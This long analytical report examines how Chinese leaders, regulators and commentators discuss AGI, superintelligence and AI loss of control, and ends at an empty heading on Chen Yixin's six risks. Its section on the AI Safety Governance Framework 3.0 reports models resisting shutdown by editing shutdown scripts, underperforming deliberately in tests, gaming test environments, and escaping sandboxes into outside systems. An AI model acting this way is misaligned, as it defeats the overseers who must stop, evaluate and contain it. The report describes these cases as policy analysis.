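# How China discusses artificial superintelligence, and how the United States has responded

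## Terms, speakers and how Chinese official statements are read

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that would far surpass the best human minds in nearly every field. In September 2025, Wu Yongming, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, called artificial general intelligence a certainty and ASI the ultimate goal. His remarks cast doubt on a common view in the United States that American laboratories wanted to build ASI while Chinese firms and officials cared about practical uses of AI. NBC News reported that China was "starting to talk" about superintelligence, according to *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025), a notice from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Chinese scientists, regulators, newspaper editors and Party theorists have since written about it too, some describing it as a goal and others as a danger. This section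 covers what a reader can infer from such statements about what China will do.

Analysts have reached opposite conclusions. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research group, took Wu's words as one sign that the Party-state now sees general intelligence as attainable and necessary. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, independent researcher Kristy Loke concluded from a leadership meeting five months earlier that China meant to compete by adopting AI, not by racing to general intelligence. They disagree partly because they studied different speakers. Wu can direct Alibaba's money but not the state's, which only the leadership controls. They also disagree partly because the Chinese terms do not correspond exactly to English ones.

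### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI, 通用人工智能) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The Chinese term is looser. Its first two characters, *tongyong*, mean "for general use" and also appear in the Chinese for "general-purpose technology", economists' label for technologies like electricity. Chinese researchers often apply the term to machines with bodies. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) found that China's top state-funded AI institutes were exploring embodied systems as an alternative route to AGI. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, quoted in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), likewise finds that Chinese scientists expect human-level intelligence to need contact with the physical world. So an official who promises progress on 通用人工智能 may have factory robots in mind. ShanghaiTech University's *从 AGI 到 ASI* (2026),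 a discussion note on the path from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), extends "AGI" to systems that exceed the human level as well as those that reach it.

Superintelligence (超级智能, sometimes 人工超级智能) is easier to translate, and the confusion over it comes mostly from American usage. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the official term now covers ordinary AI. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* had to explain that a Meta executive who warned of superintelligence meant the word in its older sense.

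Recursive self-improvement (递归自我改进) means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, in a loop. In *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究*, a column on existential risk for the Sina Finance website, Yu (2026) gives a second Chinese name, 自我进化, or "self-evolution". That name does not include the idea of a loop, and writers can also apply it to a system that merely learns from its own output.

An intelligence explosion (智能爆炸) is the very fast rise in ability that such a loop might cause. Yu's column describes ten years of progress happening in one year or less. The ShanghaiTech note treats a single sudden explosion as less likely than a long series of AI-driven breakthroughs. Some texts use 智能爆发 instead. 爆炸 is used for a bomb going off, while 爆发 is used for a volcanic eruption, an epidemic or a burst of enthusiasm. A November 2026 article in the Party journal *Qiushi* uses 智能爆发, and *Trump on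 superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that some Chinese readers take the term as the milder "intelligence burst".

Loss of control (失控) means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. *AI会否失控毁灭人类？*, an article in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, uses the strict definition from the International AI Safety Report 2026, in which a system has moved beyond effective human control and regaining control is extremely hard or impossible. In ordinary Chinese, though, the same word can describe a driver losing control of a car or a government losing control of prices, so the word alone does not show that a writer means AI that people can no longer control. For example, *弥合数智鸿沟 推动人工智能普惠发展* (2026), a column by two scholars in the newspaper Guangming Daily, urges readers to guard against AI 失控 as part of an argument about sharing technology with poorer countries.

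The hardest term is *anquan* (安全), which covers both safety (from accidents) and security (from enemies). In July 2026 Xi Jinping, China's president and the Party's general secretary, asked the World AI Conference in Shanghai: 当算法参与决策，安全如何保障？ If this is translated as "When algorithms take part in decisions, how can safety be ensured?", the question is about systems that make harmful mistakes. If "safety" is replaced with "security", Xi seems to be asking about hackers, hostile states or threats to political order. Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* uses "security". The rest of the speech does not settle which meaning he intended. Xi also criticised countries that stretch the concept of national security (国家安全) in AI, according to HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜中國AI的開放邏輯* (2026), a reprint from a state broadcaster's social media account. But ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos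 Moment* uses "safety baseline" in its English version of a passage about misuse and human control.

Translation can make it look as if policy has changed when it hasn't. In 2018, DigiChina's editors translated a phrase of Xi's, 安全、可靠、可控, as "secure, reliable, and controllable". When Xi repeated it in 2025, contributors to DigiChina translated it as "safe, reliable, and controllable". A reader comparing only the English versions could think that Xi had shifted his emphasis from security to safety.

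### Who speaks, and with what authority

Analysts read Chinese official statements with a method that Alice Miller, in *Valedictory*, traces to wartime analysts of Nazi propaganda and later students of the Soviet press. Chinese officials argue over policy largely in restricted "internal" publications, and the leadership uses the public media to announce and explain a line once it has decided on one. The wording of important public texts is therefore deliberate, down to the order of a list. From 1964 Chinese media always named agriculture first among the "four modernizations", but in February 1981 they suddenly put industry first, without explanation. Analysts of Chinese statements on superintelligence likewise look for a new phrase in a formula that officials otherwise repeat unchanged.

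How much such a change matters depends on the issuer's rank. The table lists speakers from most to least authoritative.

| Speaker | What the speaker can commit the state to |
|---|---|
| Xi Jinping and the Politburo, the Party's leadership body | The general direction of policy, which officials everywhere must follow; others write the details |
| The State Council (China's cabinet), through its plans | Targets, deadlines and tasks for ministries and local governments |
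| Ministries and regulators | Binding rules and penalties in their own fields; for the foreign ministry, diplomatic positions |
| Standards bodies | Technical requirements, which bind companies when a law or regulator makes them compulsory |
| *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal | Nothing directly; leaders and officials use it to explain the Party line |
| People's Daily, including its pen name Zhong Sheng | Nothing directly; its editorials announce positions that leaders have already taken |
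| Global Times and China Daily | Nothing |
| Scholars | Nothing, unless officials take up their advice |
| Companies | Only their own money, staff and products |

Even a top leader's speech is only an early step in making policy. The Politburo holds study sessions at which experts brief the leaders, and Paul Triolo of the Asia Society told DigiChina that Xi uses them to signal his preferences to industry and the bureaucracy. At the April 2025 session on AI, Xi called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of the consultancy Concordia AI doubted that his call would speed anything up, since the standards agencies already had detailed workplans. Helen Toner of CSET noted that the official summary mentioned neither AGI nor superintelligence.

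State Council plans are easier to check than calls to attach great importance to something, because they contain numbers. In August 2025 the State Council issued AI+, the national programme to spread AI through the economy and government. It set a target of 70% penetration for AI devices, agents and applications by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026), a column in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. The instruments that affect companies most directly rank below these plans. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* lists them as developer obligations, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing.

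The authority of a *Qiushi* article depends on its byline as well as the journal. Manoj's *Deep Dive into Qiushi's Latest Edition* describes a 2026 issue that led with an excerpt from a speech by Xi and also carried a piece from the editorial department and signed articles. Yu Xiaohui wrote *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (2026) for the journal as president of a state research academy. It is a well-placed opinion on AI competition, but still one official's article. The journal's website also carries work first published elsewhere. *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), for example, collects three scholars' essays on what people need as AI grows stronger, which first appeared in another periodical, *Hongqi Wengao*. Citing them as *Qiushi*'s own position would overstate their authority.

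People's Daily is the Party's official newspaper, and CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes it as the designated platform for the Party's official views. Its unsigned editorials carry great weight, as do pieces signed "commentator from this newspaper", which represent the views of senior leaders, according to the guide to pen names in China Media Project's *The Repetition Complex* (2025). Articles under the pen name Zhong Sheng (钟声), a pun on "voice of China", comment on international affairs, and specialists disagree about their standing. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) records that Michael Swaine, then of the Carnegie Endowment, first classed them as quasi-authoritative and later as "at best" a prominent kind of non-authoritative source. His later judgement is safer to use.

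Global Times belongs to the publisher of People's Daily, and foreign reporters often quote it because it is quick and blunt. Miller, quoted by Swaine in The China Project, says nothing in it is authoritative "in any meaningful sense" because it is a commercial paper and does not represent its parent. China Daily, the state's English-language newspaper, is written mainly for foreigners.

The distinction mattered in September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for more moderate development of frontier models, the most capable AI models. Global Times published an editorial attacking Anthropic's "Cold War playbook", and China Daily called the three executives' appeals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. The foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was also critical. He warned against "fearmongering" and called for open and inclusive development, but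 in the remarks that CNA reported, he named no company and alleged no plot. Only Guo was stating a government position, so a headline such as "China says slowdown is a plot" would have attributed the newspapers' view to the government.

Scholars are harder to place in the table. Chinese specialists have disagreed in print since the mid-1990s, and Miller left open whether a given article reflects a view held within the leadership or is an expert's attempt to get the leadership's attention. Some of these experts advise the government, but their advice becomes policy only when someone higher in the table adopts it.

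### Three tests for a statement

Three questions turn this ranking into something usable. Who issued the statement? For which audience? And did money or rules follow?

Consider an invented sentence: "China must prepare early for superintelligence and ensure that it remains under human control." Suppose first that it appears in a State Council plan. The State Council can give orders to ministries and provinces, and the audience is the officials who must carry them out and will look for anything that affects their budgets. The sentence would be important but ambiguous, because "prepare early" could lead to a large computing programme and "remains under human control" to compulsory testing before release. To tell which would follow, an analyst would apply the third test and look over the next year or so for a lead ministry, a research fund, a draft standard or a licensing rule. If funding appeared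 but no testing rule did, the plan would have started a race despite its promise of human control. If neither appeared, the sentence was a slogan, even though it came from a very senior body.

If the same sentence appeared word for word in a professor's column in China Daily, it would be one person's statement, published with an editor's consent, and no ministry would have to act on it. The paper's audience is largely foreign, so the column might be meant to reassure or persuade people abroad. It would still show that an editor thought the subject printable. Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist at Cornell University, told The China Project that such pieces give insight into "the bounds of acceptable policy debate in China". If a regulator later wrote the professor's wording into a rule, the rule would be the evidence of official policy, rather than the column.

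China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) is an interview in which Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences discusses why safety should be the top priority. The editor's note says the views do not necessarily represent those of China Daily, let alone the government's, though readers might take them for the Party's because a commentator from People's Daily asked the questions.

The audience test also applies to higher-level sources. According to the Lowy Institute's *Behind Zhong Sheng pseudonym*, Zhong Sheng's 2025 commentaries on tariffs cited American experts and American economic history to influence debate in the United States. A text written for Americans is good evidence of what its writers want Americans to believe, but weaker evidence of what Chinese officials have been told to do.

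All three tests assess statements, so they help little when officials don't mention a subject. Much of the debate before a decision happens in private, so the absence of the word "superintelligence" from the April 2025 summary doesn't prove that the leaders never discussed it. Toner herself called the summary "only one brief glimpse" of the Party's thinking.

### Main events, 2023 to December 2026

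- October 2023: China's foreign ministry issues the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Fudan University scholars date to the 20th.
- 2024: Chinese and US officials open AI talks in Geneva, and the two governments agree on human control of nuclear command, steps that The Standard's *Guardrails for the machine age* describes as a foundation for later diplomacy. In September Chinese regulators oversee the release of a first AI safety framework with a loss-of-control scenario, as Reuters recounts in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.
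- April 2025: Xi leads a Politburo study session on AI.
- July and August 2025: China publishes its Global AI Governance Action Plan (26 July), and the State Council launches AI+.
- September 2025: Alibaba's chief executive names ASI as the ultimate goal; regulators release an expanded safety framework.
- May 2026: Xi and Trump, meeting in Beijing, agree to launch a government dialogue on AI, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).
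- July 2026: Xi tells the World AI Conference that AI should always remain under human control.
- September 2026: The two governments agree on a formal AI dialogue mechanism (26 September); Trump orders the change of name to "Super Intelligence" (29 September).
- November 2026: *Qiushi* publishes its article on an intelligence explosion; Xi and Trump meet in Shenzhen (19 November), and Trump announces the next day that they have agreed on "joint guardrails".

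## Party plans and leaders' speeches

China's most senior bodies have published very little about AI that would surpass people. The word "superintelligence" does not appear in the official summary of the Politburo's April 2025 session on AI, the AI+ opinions of August 2025, the AI chapters of the current Five-Year Plan or Xi's July 2026 speech in Shanghai. Of these, only the Five-Year Plan mentions AGI, in part of one sentence. The texts are mostly about factories, consumer devices, computing power and, increasingly, risk.

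### AGI in the 2017 plan and the 2023 Politburo line

The State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT. MacroPolo's *ChinAI Archive* summarises the plan's goals for China as keeping pace with the leading countries by 2020, making major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025 and becoming the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. The numerical targets for those years were for industrial output, including more than 1 trillion yuan from the core AI industry by 2030. Xi announced in July 2026 that the core industries of the "smart economy" had already reached that sum, though the two categories may not match.

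The Chinese term for AGI appears in the 2017 plan. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* quotes the plan's reference to "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". But *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, found that this plan and the documents after it rarely mention general systems. Although Jamestown was looking for signs of high ambition, it cites nothing in the plan about superintelligence.

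The Politburo first used the term "general AI" in a readout in April 2023. Jiang and Feng reported in the South China Morning Post that the readout came from its quarterly meeting on the economy. The passage, translated in ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance*, mentions general AI straight after electric vehicles, charging stations and power grids. The leaders wanted officials to attend to its development, build an "innovation ecosystem" and prevent risks.

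English versions differ in how much weight they give that last item. Jiang and Feng's version reads "take risk prevention into account", which makes it sound like an afterthought, while ChinaTalk's reads "prioritizing risk prevention". GovAI's more literal version uses the same phrase about attaching importance for both developing general AI and preventing risk, so in that version the Politburo ranked neither above the other. The passage doesn't mention superintelligence or specify which risks the leaders had in mind.

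### The April 2025 Politburo session

Two years later the Politburo held a whole study session on AI, its first since 2018. The public record is a summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), whose headline quotes Xi's instruction to "be strongly oriented toward applications". Xi also wanted China to "win superiority in the field of AI", which he said required breakthroughs in "basic theory, methods, and tools" and the country's own advanced chips and foundational software. He therefore wanted research as well as applications, but he spoke of superiority in AI generally, and the summary does not contain the term the Politburo had used in 2023.

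The lecturer, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, specializes in computer vision and pattern recognition. Toner told DigiChina that inviting him suggested no special interest in newer developments such as large language models or AGI.

The passage on risk was stronger than before. Xi spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges", and Wagner and Zhou of Concordia AI believed that no Chinese leader had previously called AI risks "unprecedented". They also noted that safety got its own paragraph, whereas such readouts usually give it a sentence or two. Xi asked for monitoring, warning and emergency systems to ensure "the safety, reliability, and controllability of AI".

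Xi did not name a technology or describe an accident, so the emergency response system could be meant for deepfakes or a power grid failure as easily as for a model that its developers can't shut down. Wagner and Zhou found similar mechanisms in China's 2021 AI ethics guidelines and its February 2025 emergency plan, so the main change was that Xi gave them more prominence. They thought it plausible but unconfirmed that the session had covered risks from the most advanced models.

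### What the AI+ targets count

The State Council (2025) turned the instruction about applications into numbers with its AI+ targets, which call for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart terminals and intelligent agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Agents are AI programs that carry out tasks for a user. Smart terminals are mostly consumer products, and the State Council's examples are connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home devices and wearables.

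The targets therefore measure use. A phone maker that put a mediocre assistant on every handset would help China reach 90%, while a laboratory that built a system better than any living scientist and kept it in-house would not. The State Council also did not specify what the percentages refer to. Reaching 70% of people would be very different from reaching 70% of companies or of devices sold, and a ministry that wanted to report success would have some freedom to choose among these measures.

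The opinions cover advanced research but do not mention AGI or superintelligence. The State Council supports "multi-path technology exploration and underlying model architecture innovation" and wants faster progress on "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing cluster technology". A government seeking AGI would want both, but so would one that wanted cheaper and better models for its factories.

The State Council repeated the April language about risk monitoring, warning and emergency response. It named the opacity of "black-box" models, hallucinations (false output worded as fact) and algorithmic bias, which are all faults of systems already on the market, but did not mention loss of control over AI.

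### Half a sentence in the Five-Year Plan

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, covers the years to 2030 and mentions AGI in a section on algorithms. In Euclera's English translation, the state will encourage work on agents, embodied intelligence and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* called this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. That claim leaves out the research topic in the 2017 plan, though a Five-Year Plan carries more weight than a list of research topics.

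Most specialists took "exploring" as a hedge. Trivium suggested that Beijing was not convinced that ever larger models were the only route to more general abilities, and that it might not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), published in Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, found no sign of a near-term timeline in the phrase. Johanna Costigan, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the plan, noted that the Government Work Report, which sets out the government's tasks for the year, left out AGI, unlike the plan. Costigan concluded that officials see AGI as a longer-term goal, not pressing enough for a one-year plan.

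Costigan also translates the term as "general-purpose AI", which would make the goal much more modest. Readers of a post on the forum LessWrong, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, argued over the same point, and one noted that the goal takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. The plan's next sentence is evidence against the modest translation, because in it the drafters promise to develop "general-purpose large language models" alongside models for particular industries. Such models already exist, so nobody needs to explore pathways towards them. The drafters probably meant something that nobody had yet built, although the wording doesn't show whether they meant a machine that matches people at intellectual work or a capable robot.

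The plan has no target for artificial superintelligence. Its 20 main indicators include growth in research spending of more than 7% a year and a rise in the digital economy's core industries to 12.5% of GDP, but none measures what AI systems can do. The drafters promised feasibility studies for the very large computing clusters that frontier training needs.

AI as a whole became much more prominent in the plan. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions, up from six in the 2021 plan. Concordia AI counted only 30, but any plausible method would show a clear increase. The section on regulation includes a "full-lifecycle AI risk management system" and the familiar measures of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The harms it names are "data abuse, deepfakes, and privacy breaches".

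### Xi in Shanghai: whose control?

Xi's address to the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026 is better evidence of his views than anything from the Politburo, because the government published the whole text. *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026) describes AI as "a trusted tool for humanity" and asks governments to "ensure that AI is always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). Near the end, Xi asked for measures "to forestall loss of control" (失控). In the Chinese text, he said that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly governments must improve those measures. Xi did not mention AGI or superintelligence, but he did ask how people should get along with "thinking machines".

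In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called this Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. Arcesati also highlighted Xi's distinction between "inherent" risks, which would come from the systems themselves, such as a flaw in a model's design, and "secondary" risks, which would come from their effects on society. Even so, Arcesati was not persuaded that Chinese leaders share the worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intended. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift", since leaders used to put safety at the bottom of their remarks. Lu attributed the shift to Chinese models having come close to the frontier, which gave Beijing more reason to show foreign audiences that it shared their concerns. She left open whether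 action would follow.

Xi did not explain who "human" refers to. Arcesati notes that "control" in Chinese AI policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi used the word in two ways in April 2025. He wanted AI to be controllable (可控) and chips and software to be 自主可控, which DigiChina's editors explain as free from problematic dependence on foreigners.

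If a hospital in Chengdu runs an American model that its staff can switch off at any moment, people control the system but China doesn't control the technology. If the hospital replaces it with a Chinese agent that ignores instructions to stop, the supply chain is secure but the staff have lost control of the system. An official who had heard only that AI must be "controllable" could object to either arrangement. "Always under human control" is clearer because it specifies control by people rather than machines, but it doesn't specify which people. A chatbot that censors its answers on the Party's orders is under human control, and so is one that a single company can redirect without telling anyone.

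Xi then told the conference that countries should "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and should not put their own security above that of others. In a report carried by Mint (2026), the Wall Street Journal interpreted this as veiled criticism of the American ban on selling China the most advanced AI chips.

The two requests are compatible in principle, because one concerns what machines may do and the other concerns what governments may withhold from each other. They conflict when someone proposes to keep AI under control by restricting who can buy chips or download a powerful model. Xi's wording lets China accept the purpose of such restrictions while rejecting the restrictions. Arcesati mentions press reports that China might restrict access to its own open-source models. If it did so on security grounds, foreign governments could cite Xi's objection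 against China.

### Applications first, or AGI at the centre?

On one reading of this record, the leadership wants AI to be widely used and regards it as one enabling technology among several. Loke drew the point about wide use from the 2025 session. She linked the session's emphasis on adoption to Xi's 2020 "Four Orientations", which say that economic value should guide science policy. She also noted that after ChatGPT's release the government worked to widen access to data and computing power rather than concentrate its resources on a few chosen AGI champions.

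The AI+ opinions set numerical targets only for adoption. The Five-Year Plan lists embodied AI among future industries, along with quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion power, brain-computer interfaces and 6G. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese financial outlet Caixin, called the central government's tone in the plan "remarkably subdued".

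But "one among several" understates AI's place in the Five-Year Plan. The plan gives AI an action programme that ranges from science and industry to public services and diplomacy, and Triolo described AI as "the organizing logic for a broad industrial transformation". Quantum technology and 6G have no comparable role in the plan. The texts support the view that China's leaders put applications first, but not that they see AI as just another promising industry.

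Jamestown argued in October 2025 that AGI had become "a top-priority project" for the Party. In its account, the 2017 plan made general intelligence a long-term research goal, and in 2018 Xi pressed scientists to enter uncharted territory. Local governments then experimented, and by August 2025 the State Council had written "AGI-linked targets" into national policy. Jamestown acknowledges the emphasis on applications but argues that applications and frontier research support each other, since applications bring the Party revenue and legitimacy while frontier research opens the way to AGI.

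Jamestown's local evidence is the most convincing. Beijing's city government helped found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence in 2020 to work on agents with core human cognitive abilities. In 2023 the city published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI", with shared computing power and research funding. Anhui province had a three-year plan for general AI, and in April 2025 Shanghai listed embodied, brain-inspired and other kinds of intelligence as branches of general AI. The 2026 national plan used almost the same phrase about exploring paths as Beijing's 2023 measures, which fits Jamestown's view that local trials shape national plans.

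The case is much weaker for the central texts. Jamestown treats the State Council's AI+ targets as a benchmark for "applied AGI", but those targets count phones, cars and agents. Jamestown also cites a June 2025 meeting at which the industry ministry promoted "general large models" (通用大模型). In that phrase "general" is the opposite of "industry-specific", so it describes a chatbot that answers questions on any subject but not a model that only schedules work at a steel mill. If every general model counts as AGI, nearly every large AI company in the world has been pursuing AGI for years, and we learn little about Beijing from the claim.

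Jamestown relies on inference for the 2018 and 2025 sessions. It concedes that Xi's 2018 remarks did not use the term AGI, and it reads the 2025 session as a "tacit endorsement" of AGI largely because the session followed the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model. Costigan made a narrower claim at the time, that officials seemed "tacitly supportive" of AGI as long as it had economic uses and basic safety mechanisms. The Five-Year Plan supports Costigan's claim better than Jamestown's. A top-priority project would normally have a deadline, a budget or a lead agency, and the published plan gives AGI none of these.

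Jamestown's more lasting point is that a push for applications does not prove indifference to AGI. The same Five-Year Plan that expands AI+ also calls for the state to seek breakthroughs in "the fundamental theories and core AI technologies". The central texts describe a government that wants adoption now, pays for general research and accepts AGI as a long-term goal for some of its scientists. They do not commit the government to building superintelligence or to refraining from building it.

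### What these texts leave out

An official summary can omit the most important sentence of a speech. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), a long summary published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs on the day of Xi's Shanghai speech, kept "always under human control" but omitted the line about a "trusted tool" and the closing line about loss of control. Readers can spot these omissions because the full speech is public, but for Politburo sessions they usually have only the summary.

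Arcesati wrote that Xi had already warned about loss of control at a January 2026 Politburo study session on future industries, in a discussion of new technologies in general. But CSIS's translation of the readout, *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), has only an instruction to "guard against related risks", so readers can't tell from it what Xi warned about.

The absence of a term from an official text is also poor evidence of what leaders have decided. China's leaders used the term AGI in April 2023, the readout two years later omitted it, and the drafters of the Five-Year Plan brought it back in March 2026. Its absence in 2025 did not prove that Beijing had lost interest.

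A classified programme would not appear in a plan written for provincial governments and ministries to carry out. The lack of a public budget for superintelligence therefore rules out an open national campaign, but not a secret military or laboratory project. To detect a secret project, an analyst would need other evidence, such as unexplained purchases of chips or electricity. Leaders' private beliefs are even harder to determine. Xi might leave superintelligence out of a speech about economic growth because he thought it was a fantasy, or because he thought it was close and feared a panic or an American reaction.

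## Risk documents from China's regulators and security ministry

Chinese regulators have described how AI might escape human control in much more detail than Xi or the Politburo have. Their main document on this is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee has published every September since 2024. On 13 September 2026, the day before the third edition came out, State Security Minister Chen Yixin published an essay on six dangers of AI. He was mostly concerned that hostile people could use AI that works as intended against China and the Communist Party, and he did not list AI escaping its operators among the six dangers.

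### Three editions on loss of control

The committee is National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, or TC260. It belongs to the national standards administration, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, guides its work on the framework. The official release notice for the latest edition, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists one of the CAC's technical centres among the drafters. The Korean news site OhmyNews counted 26 drafting organisations.

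In an official newspaper article, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, Lin (2025) credited "the Chinese government" with drafting the 2025 edition of the framework. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) more cautiously interprets the framework as showing how technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks. It calls TC260 China's most influential AI standards body.

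TC260 released the first edition on 9 September 2024 to put China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative into practice, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English text from a European standards project in China. The drafters treated loss of control as a distant possibility. According to Reuters' summary, published by The Straits Times, they wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI that obtained outside resources by itself, copied itself, became self-aware and sought power. Such a system might compete with humans for control.

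The second edition, of 15 September 2025, added that a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in AI's intelligence might trigger it to gather resources, replicate and seek power. If abilities grow slowly, regulators can make their tests harder as models improve, but after a leap, the existing tests would have been written for a much weaker system. The edition also added a principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控). An expert commentary on the CAC's website tied the principle to threats to human survival and mentioned a possible "AI breaking loose", though a commentary has less authority than the text it explains. SESEC found that the edition kept the first's structure and introduced principles for grading risks by seriousness.

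TC260 had not explained in 2025 what would cause a leap, but its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) names a possible cause. The preface says that AI has already begun to show a self-accelerating tendency, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves (自我递归提升). It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. Bloomberg pointed out, in The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had cited the same dynamic two days earlier as a reason to slow down. TC260 drew a milder conclusion and did not ask developers in that passage to stop or delay anything.

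The other addition concerns deception. To complete a task, the drafters write, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safeguards. It may even deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A box in the text gives examples from industry reports:

- Some models refused to stop after a user ordered a shutdown, and edited or disabled the shutdown script so that they could go on with the task.
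- Some noticed that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better result.
- Some exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, broke out of it and intruded into real systems outside.

In 2024 the drafters described the seizing of outside resources as something a future, self-aware AI might do. By 2026 they listed it among present-day model defects, alongside false output and malicious prompts. Their explanation no longer required self-awareness, because a model could seize resources just to complete its task. They were more tentative about a general escape from human control, which they still say "may even" happen and list among AI's wider effects on society.

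TC260 does not name the models in the box. The break-in resembles an incident of July 2026, described in Mint's *AI race*, in which an OpenAI agent left its test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chinese regulators also had to consider Chinese models. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a sandbox (an isolated test environment) at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Reuters.

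The drafters also describe an agent that has a legitimate task but decides by itself to launch a cyberattack and carries it out. In a severe case, they write, this could cause a large-scale incident without warning. They want timely action on risks to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展) and research towards agreed principles for catastrophic AI risks. The 2026 version of the loss-of-control principle, published within two months of Xi's July speech, ends with his wording about keeping AI always under human control. Xi had probably taken some of his own vocabulary from the 2025 edition. That edition added "derivative" risks to the "inherent" ones, according to Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law, whose comparison of the editions OhmyNews reports. Xi used the same pair of terms in Shanghai the following summer.

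In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website 央广网, Li Yangchun, of one of the research bodies that drafted the framework, described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's technical centre acknowledged in the same report that China still lacks regular professional testing of models' safety guardrails. The drafters also acknowledge that a model may be able to recognise a test and hide what it can do. If so, good results from all three checks could be wrong.

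An appendix on agents offers more protection against this, because its controls do not depend on a model's honesty in a test. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs. A person should approve high-risk operations, and the operator should revoke a retired agent's credentials and end any processes still running. OhmyNews compares the scheme to personnel management, from hiring to departure. The scheme suits an agent that handles a company's invoices, but it would do less about a model that helps design its successor inside a laboratory, where the self-acceleration described in the preface would take place.

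China also uses the framework in diplomacy. When a reporter asked about American warnings on AI on 15 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun cited the new edition as proof of China's efforts, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Mint took the simultaneous English version as a sign that Beijing was writing for Western readers. It may have been, but much of the text, such as the advice on agent permissions, is plainly meant for Chinese engineers and compliance staff.

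### The frontier AI risk report

The leaders' texts avoid the word "superintelligence", but a second document from September 2026 apparently covers the subject. Samm Sacks, of the American think tank New America, described it in November in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan as a report on frontier AI risk that is linked to the CAC and complements the new framework. The risks it covers range from attacks on energy, transport, health care and other critical infrastructure to a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligent AI. The report recommends evaluating systems before deployment, monitoring them and verifying that they are safe. Sacks thinks a reader could easily mistake it for an American or European safety memo.

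Sacks does not name the authors, and the order of the risks in the column may reflect likelihood, severity or just convenience. "Linked to" the CAC could describe one of the regulator's own research centres or an outside institute with a contract, which would differ considerably in authority. Because the column is in Arabic, the original Chinese term for "superintelligent" is uncertain. If the authors wrote 超级智能, people close to the regulator are discussing superintelligence as a possible catastrophe. That would not mean the CAC has adopted a position on it, let alone the leadership.

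### Chen Yixin's six risks

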